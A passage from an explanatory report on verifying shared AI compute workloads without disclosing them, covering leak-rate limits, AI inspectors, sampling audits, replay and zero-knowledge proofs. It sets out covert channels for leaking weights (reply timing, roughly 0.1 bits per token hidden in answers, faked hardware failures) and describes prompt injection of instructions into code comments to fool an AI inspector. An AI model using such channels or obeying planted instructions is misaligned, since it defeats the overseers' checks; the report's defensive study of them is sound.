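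A compute facility could use the same method to check the hospitals' notes for passages copied from a secret list of forbidden documents, without seeing the notes. SecureDNA also lists variants of some hazards in advance, because biologists can predict which changes leave a sequence dangerous. But nobody could list every way to reword a paragraph about a pathogen, and there are many more ways to write a training program that does the same thing. SecureDNA's success is therefore strong evidence that hidden matching works at scale, but weak evidence that software can judge what a program is for.

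### How much can leak out?

No protected environment is perfectly sealed. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to keep hidden signals below some thousands of bits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years, to leak. The table gives the same calculation for smaller secrets.

| Secret | Size | Time to leave at 1,000 bits a second | Yes-or-no answers needed |
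|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second | 256 |
| One clinical note | 1.6 kilobytes | 13 seconds | 12,800 |
| A one-page training method | 3 kilobytes | 24 seconds | 24,000 |
| A program of a few thousand lines | 100 kilobytes | 13 minutes | 800,000 |
| The hospitals' add-on | 300 megabytes | 28 days | 2.4 billion |
| The hospitals' full model | 140 gigabytes | 35 years | 1.1 trillion |
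| A very large model | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 8 trillion |

Limiting outgoing data to 1,000 bits a second therefore protects large models very well but barely protects short secrets. A facility couldn't limit the training job this way, because the finished weights have to leave. It can set a much lower limit for the inspection, which only has to output a one-word verdict. Cankaya warns that even a few bits may matter in an inspection room that holds weights and customers' data, but adds that the room might need only three server racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

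The last column of the table depends on the agreed answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among four answers carries at most two. Rowstron allows "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", with a limit of about 40 questions a session, so a session can reveal at most

40 × 2 = 80 bits.

That is too little for an encryption key, but four sessions could reveal 320 bits, which is enough. The limit therefore has to cover all inspections of an applicant's files, whoever requests them. Repeated answers matter even when the questions are fixed. If the hospitals' inspector reported on each of the four questions separately, with three possible answers each, it could send 81 different messages, or about 6.3 bits. A single overall verdict with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits.

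A dishonest inspector can leak more information through the timing of its reply than through the reply itself. If it may reply at any second within 20 minutes, it can choose among 1,200 moments, which adds about 10 bits to each reply. Rowstron suggests making every reply take a fixed time, such as 20 minutes, but didn't implement this.

Even with a limit on bits, the answers can reveal valuable information. A competitor who already suspects that a rival uses a certain method needs only one truthful "yes" to confirm it, and forty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among a trillion. The applicant's best protection is therefore to see every question in advance and refuse any unrelated to the rule, which Rowstron mentions as an easy addition.

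To check an answer before it leaves, the owner of the files, the verifier and a third party would each run the inspection on their own machines inside the sealed room and compare the results, as Cankaya proposes for other outgoing traffic. The answer may leave only if all the machines agree, and any disagreement stops the release and starts an investigation. If everything is in order, the answer contains only the fingerprints of the files the verifier asked about; otherwise, it may point to the fingerprints of the suspicious files.

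Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. A warhead's radiation reveals its design, so researchers built CIVET, a device that measures the radiation but shows inspectors only "go" or "no-go". It runs jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can examine. But CIVET always performs the same check, and an AI inspector can't use such simple hardware because it needs some of the most complicated chips in existence.

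Cross-checks protect against a machine that leaks information or falsifies its verdict, but they can't correct a mistake that all the machines make. Machines that run the same model with the same settings will all give the same wrong answer. If they run different models, they will disagree more often, and somebody has to investigate each disagreement.

### Why no inspector can judge every program

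In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no inspection software can correctly answer a question about what programs do for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

No software inspector can always tell whether a program will ever train a model on forbidden data. If one could, it could also tell whether any program Q eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do in every case. Someone would only need to write a second program that runs Q to its end and then trains on forbidden data. The second program would break the rule only if Q finishes, so the inspector's verdict on it would reveal whether Q finishes.

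Because jobs at a compute facility have a time limit, the theorem does not in principle rule out inspecting a program by running it and watching what it does. For the hospitals, the inspection alone would take about 46 hours on 64 chips.

The better way around this problem is to accept only programs that an inspector can follow. A facility could offer a few standard training programs and let applicants fill in the settings, or require a limited programming language in which every loop has a fixed maximum length and no program can write new code while it runs. These restrictions would hardly affect the hospitals, but they would burden developers with unpublished methods, who have the most to gain from sealed inspection.

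If the facility accepts arbitrary code instead, some of its screening decisions will be wrong. Refusing code that the software can't analyze turns away some honest applicants, while admitting that code lets some dishonest ones through. Even if the software analyzed the code perfectly, somebody would still have to test the finished model, perhaps using the approach tried in the OpenMined pilot.

### How often do AI inspectors get it wrong?

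Rowstron's April 2026 experiment is the closest test of this idea. An AI auditor based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview examined the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating it as secret. A second AI agent, which couldn't see the code, split five broad questions into small ones and received one of the four permitted answers to each. An audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 small questions, so an allowance of 40 would not cover every audit.

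The auditor did well at judging whether the code matched the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. With the right papers, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes", and the other five answers seemed correct when a person checked them. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong papers, all 42 answers became "no".

The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. A change of paper should not have affected the answers, yet 18 of the 63 changed. On cryptography, the question most like a security check, 8 of 21 changed, and five of those switched between "yes" and "no". Rowstron thinks most of the changed verdicts were borderline, but an applicant's access could still depend on one of them.

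Rowstron also had Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files, answer the same questions. Its answers differed from the auditor's in 11 of 105 cases. In one, the auditor had called a codebase complete although, according to the tool, its source files were empty skeletons. In another, the auditor had reported insecure home-made cryptography that the tool couldn't find. The tool can also be wrong. It runs on the same family of models as the auditor, so the two may share mistakes, and Rowstron didn't check every statement by hand.

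Newer models probably make fewer such errors. The experiment also imitated the protected hardware instead of using it, and the auditor sent the code to Google's model over the internet. Rowstron accepted this because models small enough to fit inside a protected environment were less capable. That compromise is less necessary now that a server of protected chips can run models with hundreds of billions of parameters with little loss of speed.

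Some questions don't need a language model. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, to check whether colourings of small networks followed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. It succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the checking. The hospitals' inspector should likewise use ordinary software for counting and matching, and use the AI model only for questions such as whether a note is really a clinical note.

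Deliberate deception is harder to deal with than honest mistakes. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant hides instructions to the AI inspector in its own files, such as a code comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that an inspector that has to read the files can't avoid reading such instructions, and relies on evidence instead. The applicant fingerprints every file before the inspection starts, so it can't change a file partway through, and both sides sign a record of everything the inspector read. An applicant that cheats leaves signed proof of it, which may deter a company that fears a lawsuit but helps much less if the job produces a dangerous model before anyone examines the proof.

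Both sides can verify an inspector model whose weights are public, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that an attacker can also practise against it privately until a trick works. A facility could reduce this risk by approving several models and choosing one at random once the applicant can no longer change its files, though a trick that fools one model may well fool others.

Even an imperfect sealed inspector could spare many honest applicants from showing their files to a person. The hypothetical facility described earlier picked out 880 applications a year for deeper review, of which 26 broke the rules. If the inspector got one in ten wrong, about the rate at which Rowstron's two systems disagreed, it would clear 769 of the 854 honest applicants. Human reviewers would read about 108 applications, including those from the other 85 honest applicants, which would take five people instead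 of 40. But about three of the 26 rule-breakers would get through, and probably more if they had practised evading the inspector.

### Secret rules

So far the applicant has known what the inspector is looking for. A reviewer may want to hide that, since anyone who knows the exact test can prepare for it. SecureDNA's developers told Sherman and colleagues that most hazards on their list are already public. Secrecy matters more for the few newly discovered hazards and for the choice of variants, which SecureDNA occasionally changes.

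A secret list also needs protection from applicants, because each verdict reveals a little about the list as well as the files. SecureDNA therefore limits how many queries each DNA maker can send. Sherman and colleagues found that a flaw in how SecureDNA's computers identified one another could let an attacker bypass those limits if one of the servers was corrupt. Version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw. A facility with secret tests would need similar limits and would have to count related applicants' attempts together.

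If the list of questions is secret, the applicant can't object to any of them. The list could include a question that has nothing to do with safety and reveals to a rival whether the applicant uses a particular method. After a refusal, the applicant wouldn't know whether it had broken a rule, run into a badly written one or been singled out by a hostile member state. Secrecy also conflicts with the private explanation that makes an "unclear" verdict workable, because a full explanation would reveal the secret rule.

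The OpenMined pilot suggests a partial answer, because both sides read the program while the model and the test questions stayed secret. An applicant could similarly read the inspection program without seeing the secret list, and at least confirm that it sends out only one word. The facility could also publish a fingerprint of its secret list each month and later prove to an auditor that it used the same list for everyone. SecureDNA explains some of its verdicts by showing which parts of an order match a publicly known hazard. It also has certificates that let authorised laboratories order listed sequences. A hospital with a good reason to hold bacterial DNA could get a similar exemption from the facility.

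For refusals under a secret rule, the facility would need an appeal panel allowed to read both the rule and the disputed files. Its members would remember what they read, so an applicant would have to decide whether the job was worth the risk of disclosure.

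## Can a declared workload be checked later without disclosing it?

A reviewer who approves a job in advance doesn't see what it does once it starts. The applicant may declare clinical notes and train on something else, or the approved program may load a file that nobody inspected. An auditor could check by reading everything afterwards, but that would expose what the applicant wants to keep private. The alternative is to record evidence while the job runs, in a form that can't be changed later, and have the auditor inspect only small, random pieces of it.

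Cankaya based a design for rival states on this idea. Devices fingerprint files and traffic while the machines work. The reviewer receives only the fingerprints, and the inspected party keeps the content. Later, the reviewer picks some fingerprints at random, and the inspected party must feed the matching content into a guarded set of machines, which check it and send out a short verdict.

### Fingerprints first, content later

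Each fingerprint is a commitment, like the one a facility records for an approved program. A common type is 256 bits long, whatever the file's size. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint, so the applicant can't replace a forbidden file with an innocent one after learning which records the reviewer wants. A snooper could still guess a very short record, such as a patient's name, just as they could guess a short piece of DNA. The applicant prevents this by adding a long random number to each record and keeping that number secret until it reveals the record.

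One fingerprint can cover all of the hospitals' 25 million notes. The program fingerprints each note, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, repeating the pairing until only one fingerprint is left, which takes 25 rounds. To show later that a particular note was in the set without disclosing the other notes, the consortium supplies that note and one neighbouring fingerprint from each round. These fingerprints total about 800 bytes.

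Neither side should be able to influence which records are chosen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a coin-flip protocol for a similar purpose. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal them, and a simple rule combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random. As with the mailbox at uranium plants, the applicant has to hand over its fingerprints before the draw.

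### When the facility owns the machines

In designs for rival states, the inspected party already has all the content. A shared facility, by contrast, runs applicants' jobs on its own machines, so it could record the unencrypted content of every job. This would make audits easy, since no applicant could lose or alter a record. It would also put all applicants' training methods and patient records in one place, where the staff and the host state could reach them.

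A better arrangement is for the facility to store an encrypted record while the applicant keeps the key. If the job uses confidential computing, the facility sees only encrypted traffic anyway. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* allows for this by having its device fingerprint the encrypted traffic and the inspected party store the keys for later. An applicant that says it has lost a key would have to fail the check, because otherwise a cheating applicant could avoid detection by claiming the same. The applicant needs protection too, since a hostile facility could invent a record to discredit it. If both sides sign each fingerprint as the device makes it, neither can change the record alone.

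Keeping records longer helps auditors because they can examine old records with newer software, so a cheat has to evade tools that don't exist yet. But hospitals want patient data deleted as soon as possible. A fixed retention period, perhaps a year, would give auditors some of that advantage without keeping the data forever.

### Taps on the cables

Fingerprints of declared files reveal nothing about a file the applicant never declared. To catch undeclared files, somebody has to record everything that goes in and out. A network tap does this by copying the traffic on a cable. On an optical fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter that diverts part of the light.

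The cost depends on where the taps go. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's cost, and taps on the much busier links inside it about 0.2–1.5%. Taps on the storage links would record which data a job reads and which weights it saves, and taps on the links between chips would record intermediate calculations. Copper cables, which connect machines over short distances, can't be split passively, and Cankaya expects it to be at least a year before manufacturing of hardware to tap them begins. Taps themselves are an established product, and the German stock exchange uses them to monitor trading.

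A shared facility needs the inner taps less than a distrusted operator's data centre does, because it assigns the chips and starts the jobs itself. For the hospitals, taps on the storage and outside links would probably be enough.

Even tapped traffic can carry hidden messages, for instance in unused parts of a data packet or in the timing between packets. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* overwrites the unused parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule. An operator could still send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures. It could also hide about 0.1 bits per token in the model's answers if the auditor accepts small differences when recomputing them. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

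The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion.

### How many records to check

The formula for random visits to a uranium plant also works for records. If a share *p* of them is false and the reviewer picks *n* independently, all *n* are honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

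1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false.

| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |
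| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so three hundred checks are as informative about ten billion records as about a hundred thousand. Sampling therefore suits very large facilities.

Sampling deters a cheat who must stay hidden, because a single failed check is enough to expose the cheating. If an applicant falsifies 0.1% of its records every day and the reviewer checks 300 records a day, the chance of catching it is 26% on the first day and 95% over ten days. Sustained cheating is therefore too risky for anyone with a reputation or an access right to lose.

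A failed check does not always mean cheating, because a faulty memory chip or a software bug can also produce a mismatch. If honest jobs fail regularly, an applicant who cheats can blame a fault and will often be believed. The facility would have to measure how often honest jobs fail before it punished anyone, and agree with applicants on how to investigate a failure.

The formula gives much lower odds of catching a small violation, even a serious one. If the consortium hid 2,500 pages of pathogen research among its 25 million notes, they would make up 0.01% of the records, or about a million tokens. Three hundred checks would have a 3% chance of finding one of those pages, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks. If a single record is enough to do the harm, the reviewer would have to open nearly all of them. A state that badly wants one forbidden result may accept the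 risk of being caught.

### Running part of the job again

Opening a record shows what it contains but not whether the job used those contents. To check this, the reviewer can replay part of the job and compare the result with the recorded one.

Suppose the hospitals' program trains in 10,000 steps of a million tokens each, and each step takes about 16 seconds on all 64 chips. Replaying 300 random steps would take about 82 minutes and cost about $220, around 3% of the original job. But replaying a step requires the weights it started from, so the program has to save them before every step. This is manageable for a small add-on. For full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, the saved state is often about a terabyte, because it also includes running averages for every weight, and 10,000 copies would fill ten petabytes.

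The program could instead save its state every 100 steps, and the reviewer would replay all the steps between saves. However, small numerical errors build up during a long replay. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured this in training. Saving less often reduced the overhead for the original job but increased the errors in the recomputed weights. The errors stayed well within an acceptable tolerance, but any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, as the hidden messages in model answers show.

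The errors come from rounding. If a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small circuits, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are mostly not random, although many engineers treat them as noise. With the same type of chip, software, number format and division of work, repeated runs of unmodified software gave bit-for-bit identical results, except in a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The only setting that changed during a run was the number of requests in a batch, which can be logged as one whole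 number per pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of the output from four types of Nvidia chip, so the reviewer may not need the same chips as the applicant.

Keeping the log barely slows the workload. An earlier approach, which forces the software to give the same result for any batch size, reduced speed by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version. All of Cankaya's tests ran finished models. Training adds more software, more communication between chips and the whole data pipeline, and a single unpredictable component can prevent an exact match. For now, a check on the hospitals' job would probably have to accept small differences between results.

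### Whose machine does the replay?

A reviewer who owns the replay machine can be confident about what the machine runs. The reviewer can read the program and see whether it trains a model, which model it starts from and what data it uses. A modest machine is enough. If replay hardware had 1% of the facility's computing power and needed ten times as much computing per record, it could still replay one record in 1,000, and on average about 1,000 false records would get through before the reviewer caught one. However, the applicant's secrets would then sit on a machine that someone else built, and a short secret could leak despite a limit on outgoing data.

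The other choice is to replay the workload on a machine that the reviewer doesn't trust, such as the applicant's own. For this case, Cankaya suggests using a small, simple device that the reviewer does trust to supply the inputs and withhold the recorded output. The replay machine can't copy an output it hasn't seen, so it has to do the calculation, and the trusted device then compares the two outputs. If that device works only with fingerprints, the applicant reveals almost nothing, but the reviewer also learns almost nothing about the program. The reviewer can check only that certain inputs lead to certain outputs, how large both are, and roughly how much computing the calculation takes.

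*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and colleagues (2026), tries to make those few facts sufficient. It proposes requiring a data centre's work to divide into separate computations, each with limits on its inputs, outputs and computing. Running a model fits easily within these limits. A request of a million tokens is about two megabytes, and anyone with the fixed model and program can reproduce the answer from it. Training on a trillion tokens would exceed such limits about a millionfold. A cheat could cut the training into small pieces, but each piece would need the model's current state as input, which for a very large model is 10 to 20 terabytes.

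The argument is persuasive for frontier training, though a cheat would try to compress the state. It is much weaker for fine-tuning. The hospitals' add-on is about 300 megabytes, so someone could send it through in 150 pieces the size of that two-megabyte request. A shared facility could therefore use this method on applicants that promise only to run large models, but not on the hospitals, which have declared that they want to train.

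### Proofs that reveal no data

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a replay machine. The applicant proves that a calculation on certain numbers gave the declared result, and the reviewer checks the proof without seeing those numbers.

This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Take a small case, in which an applicant claims that

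[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

where the semicolons separate the rows. The reviewer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3. Multiplying the second table by them gives 23 and 31, and multiplying the first table by those gives 85 and 193. Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 3 also gives 85 and 193. If the applicant had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 10¹² small multiplications and the check about 3 × 10⁸.

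That check alone hides nothing. In a zero-knowledge proof, the applicant first commits to all the numbers, and similar random tests then run on disguised versions of them. The reviewer learns nothing about the hidden numbers except that they passed the tests.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the applicant has to redo the calculation in a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for, and account for every intermediate value. Proving one training step of an add-on for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. The table gives some of the computing requirements they collected. These come from different hardware, so they can only be compared roughly.

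| What the applicant proves | Parameters | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model processed 2,048 given tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 chip |
| The model wrote a whole answer | 270 million | One minute for up to 86 tokens, on an ordinary server |
| One training step of an add-on followed the rules | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds on one A100, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| The finished model reaches a claimed score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token text, on one A100 |

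The first row is for a system called zkLLM. Without a proof, the same pass takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which an A100 finishes in well under a second, so the slowdown is in the thousands. One 2026 test on tiny models found a slowdown of over a million. That test proved the computation with the chip's exact rounding. Most systems prove a simplified whole-number version, which was about ten times faster in the same test. Fixed overhead also inflates the measured slowdown on tiny models.

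### Does sampling make proofs affordable?

Most writers on AI verification say zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation, but the researcher who measured the millionfold slowdown disagrees, because an applicant needs to prove only the records that the reviewer picks. If 0.1% of the chips did nothing but produce proofs, they could cover one token in a billion even at that speed. An applicant who cheated could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens, or a few gigabytes of text, before the reviewer challenged one.

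Specialists objected that a proof about one token must also cover all the text before it. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, the proof takes about ten thousand times as much computation. The reply was that a model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the applicant could fingerprint those and prove only the last step. This works, but the stored results take up about 30 kilobytes per token, and a cheat could falsify them too. A billion false steps could then move about 30 terabytes of undeclared data between racks of machines. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to make secret training very slow. It would be far too much on a facility's outside links, because 30 terabytes is enough for 30 copies of a one-terabyte model.

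Xia and colleagues describe newer systems that avoid part of the problem by proving a whole generated answer at once. This weakens the objection about earlier text, but the single large proof needs a lot of memory.

The time needed for proofs already looks manageable for a facility that checks only a few hundred records. At zkLLM's speed, one chip takes 67 hours to produce 300 proofs. Ten chips could produce about 1,080 proofs a day. If none failed, the facility could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.28% of the requests were false. These figures assume a model of 13 billion parameters and requests of at most 2,048 tokens.

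For training, the cost of proof depends on how much work each record covers. Training an add-on on the hospitals' notes would take their 64 chips about 30 hours and cost $4,800. If each record covered one training step, and proving a step cost 1,000 times as much as running it, proving 300 of the 10,000 steps would cost about $144,000, or 30 times as much as the training. If the program instead committed to every passage of 2,048 tokens separately, there would be almost five million records, and proving 300 of them would cost about $300, or 6% of the cost of training. This estimate leaves out the cost of proving that the program added up the passages correctly, which the consortium would also have to do. Even so, designers of such an audit should make the records as small as possible.

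A proof would be more useful to the hospitals if it covered the type of data they declared instead of the arithmetic. The facility and the consortium would first agree on a model that sorts texts into clinical notes and everything else. The consortium could then prove that this model had classified 300 randomly chosen notes as clinical, without showing anyone the notes. At zkLLM's speed, this would cost at most about $170. Nobody seems to have tried it, and the verdicts would only be as good as the model, but it would check the declaration, which meters and fingerprints can't do.

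### What a proof leaves visible

Standard proof systems hide a model's weights but not its architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, because the proof's structure follows the model's. This would be a problem for a developer with an unusual architecture, but not for the hospitals, which use a known model. Researchers have hidden the architecture of image-recognition networks so that a proof reveals only their approximate size, but language models are much larger.

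Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check large training runs as well without disclosing them. A developer would commit to a private description of the training before it starts, then prove during the run that each sampled step followed that description. The developer could also prove that the run keeps to agreed limits. In June 2026 they estimated that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months to build and would slow training by less than 10%, and they listed 13 open problems.

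A valid proof can also be worthless, because it shows only that the conditions programmers encoded were met. If they forgot one, a dishonest applicant can satisfy the rest with false numbers. Such mistakes have turned up repeatedly in real proof systems. Experts from several states would need to examine the proof software before a facility relied on it.

### Faster methods

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that cuts the time for a proof from minutes to milliseconds. It relies on the observation that two models with clearly different outputs also differ in their internal calculations, so checking those calculations can expose a substituted model. The method covers running a model but not training one.

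The same work offers a method for finding which of two machines is wrong when they give different answers, provided that one of them reports its calculation correctly. The machines compare their calculations at the halfway point, then halfway through the half where they first disagree, and so on. A calculation with a billion steps needs about 30 comparisons, after which a referee recomputes the one step in dispute. This would suit a facility where two rival states each supply a replay machine, but both machines would have to read the applicant's files, so it does little to keep them secret.

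The most striking speed comes from a company called Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. As of 12 August 2026, Attestable hadn't disclosed which proof system it uses, so a government that distrusts the company couldn't tell what its proofs establish.

Cankaya's system overview of June 2026 relied mainly on guarded replay machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice. In a later note, Cankaya calls that version outdated because proofs will be practical sooner than expected, which would remove much of the need for a guarded room.

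### What people have built

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a summer 2026 post, describes two prototypes. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The replay compares a model's outputs while allowing for small numerical differences, so it isn't the exact replay that Cankaya recommends. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test bed of H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is the right way to test such equipment, but the post gives no results from either project.

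Lucid Computing also has a design on paper, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which builds on compartmentalization and, like Scher and Thiergart's proposal, puts the chips in small groups with slow outside links. Lucid claims only that the design would make it too expensive to train a new model ten or more times the size of today's largest, not that it would make frontier training impossible.

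In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the author wants at least one of three things before trusting such checks to slow training substantially: proof of what over 95% of the computing was for, a complete wipe of the machines' memory every few minutes, or replay strict enough to cut hidden channels below 0.01% of their capacity. The author knew of no prototype that achieved any of these. In an early test by Amodo, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left over 100 terabytes untouched.

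Most of these thresholds are meant for a verifier that doesn't control the machines. A shared facility does control them, so it could accept weaker checks. It could start with signed fingerprints, taps on its external network links and, where applicants allow them, replays. None of these measures needs new chips, but someone would still need to test the combination against a determined attacker.

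### After the job has run

An audit that finds forbidden data a month after the hospitals' job can lead to a fine or a ban, but it can't recall the model. By then the consortium may have copied the add-on to every hospital, and a less honest applicant might have passed its own model to a government that ignores the facility's rules.

The facility can avoid some of this by auditing after the run but before it releases the finished weights, which are stored on its own drives. Replaying 300 steps takes only 82 minutes, which is probably an acceptable delay for an applicant that has already waited two days for its model. If the audit fails, the facility withholds the encrypted weights. An audit before release isn't possible when a distrusted operator runs the data centre, because the operator already has the weights.

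Holding back a job's result doesn't prevent harm the job does while it runs. A model that answers questions sends out each answer within seconds, long before any audit, and an AI agent with internet access could break into another company's computers on the first night. The facility has to prevent such harm through checks before the job starts and limits during the run. The later audit mainly helps it decide whom to exclude next time.

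## Should training methods be kept secret at all?

Much of the difficulty in screening comes from unpublished training methods, because a reviewer can't say what a method does without reading it, and the methods are short enough to remember. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the non-profit research group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, proposes that governments stop protecting such methods and make companies publish them. It recommends "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China would slow AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the aim is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Without the deal, the project expects superintelligence around 2030.

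Plan A is mainly about a few leading developers in two rival countries. A shared facility would also serve hospitals and universities, so only part of the argument applies to it.

### Open code, sealed weights

Under Plan A, companies could train advanced models only in research data centres that American and Chinese auditors monitor. Records of the work would go into three databases:

- A sealed database holds the weights, the models' internal calculations, some of the training data and some settings. No human can look inside.
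- An internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI models write down. Only people working on the site can read it directly.
- A public database records whatever enters or leaves the site. Anyone can ask for an item from the internal database, or have an AI search it and write a short report, and the result becomes public.

To keep anyone from taking out the model weights, the site would limit all outgoing information to about one megabyte a second. People would bid for this capacity in an auction, and a copy of whatever they took out would go online for free. A 100-kilobyte program would take only a tenth of a second to send, so nearly every training method would become public almost at once.

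Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. A thief who hid the weights of a ten-terabyte model in 1% of the traffic would need about 32 years, which fits his claim. A thief who controlled all of the traffic would need less than four months to steal the same model, or five minutes to steal the hospitals' add-on.

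Anyone could also buy computing time at these sites and run experiments with the same access that a company's own researchers have. In that respect the sites would resemble a shared facility, although companies would still own and operate the machines.

Openness would apply to research, not to customers. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that people obviously want privacy when they talk to ChatGPT. Separate data centres would run finished models for the public. For lower-risk uses, including medicine, some of these centres could run models without recording conversations, but only models behind the frontier.

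*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains why the project's team would publish training code but not weights. It argues that training code and data show more clearly what a developer wanted the model to do. It also argues that weights are easier to abuse, because removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less compute than training a new model from published code. One reader replied that an auditor today would learn more from the weights, since more of the existing tools work on them. A member of the team then conceded that most of the training data would be in the sealed database, where only AI systems could fully audit it. Outsiders would therefore see the training code but not most of the data.

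### More people to check the work

The project favors openness mainly because it fears bad regulation more than leaks. Officials who want to know whether a new method is safe must now ask employees of the company they regulate, because few other people know the details. If the details were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes in the company's safety arguments and for signs that a company or government had trained a model to secretly serve its own interests.

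There is some practical evidence that secrecy makes reviewers worse at their job. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR, a group that assesses the risks of AI models, describes how a recent report on four leading companies was prepared. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers worked on the answers, and for months only a handful of METR's staff could see all the information. When they could finally discuss it more widely, many new considerations came up.

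This is one participant's account, and it doesn't identify a danger that METR missed. But a reviewer at a shared facility would have the same problem, because they couldn't show unfamiliar, confidential code to the few people who would recognise it.

The project also expects openness to weaken the incentive to race. For example, "neuralese" is AI reasoning that takes place in numbers people can't read instead of in written text. Many researchers would rather avoid it because it makes models harder to monitor, but a company may still work on it for fear that a rival will develop it first. If every company could see its rivals' research and copy any improvement immediately, it would have less reason to fear falling behind and would gain less from being first.

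Some people who disagree with other parts of Plan A like its openness. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI praising the push for transparency and wide distribution. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, welcomed how friendly the plan is to open source. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an otherwise critical essay, also favours broad public knowledge of how companies train AI, but expresses uncertainty about the plan's way of providing it.

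### How much would leak anyway?

The project compared full openness with three alternatives. Its guesses about leaks refer to the share of progress in methods that would get out.

| Option | Who sees new methods | Can the public check safety arguments? | Guessed share that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | Almost everyone, immediately | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered reports | Researchers and auditors at a guarded site | Partly, depending on what the reports leave out | 47% |
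| Strict isolation | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site | No | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, since there should be no new ones | Not needed | No estimate |

With filtered reports, the site's output consists of reports that both governments have approved and weights sent to the data centres that serve customers, but the researchers can also leave. The project expects most leaks to come from the researchers, who can remember a method. Strict isolation prevents these leaks by keeping researchers on site and cutting off their communication. People outside then have to trust the auditors isolated with them, because too little information gets out for anyone else to judge the work.

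The project guesses that a third of the progress would not leak even under full openness. Some of it is in large datasets that stay in the sealed database, and some depends on particular hardware or on huge collections of practice tasks for AI models. By these figures, filtered reports would keep another 20% of the progress secret, which is a small gain if it means most experts can't check the work.

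The figures are too weak to support a decision on their own. The project calls them very rough, says its members aren't security experts, and invites experts to make better forecasts. It also doesn't specify a time period. A leak after five years may do little harm, while a leak within a week could help a rival with its next model, but both count equally in the table.

### Help for hidden projects

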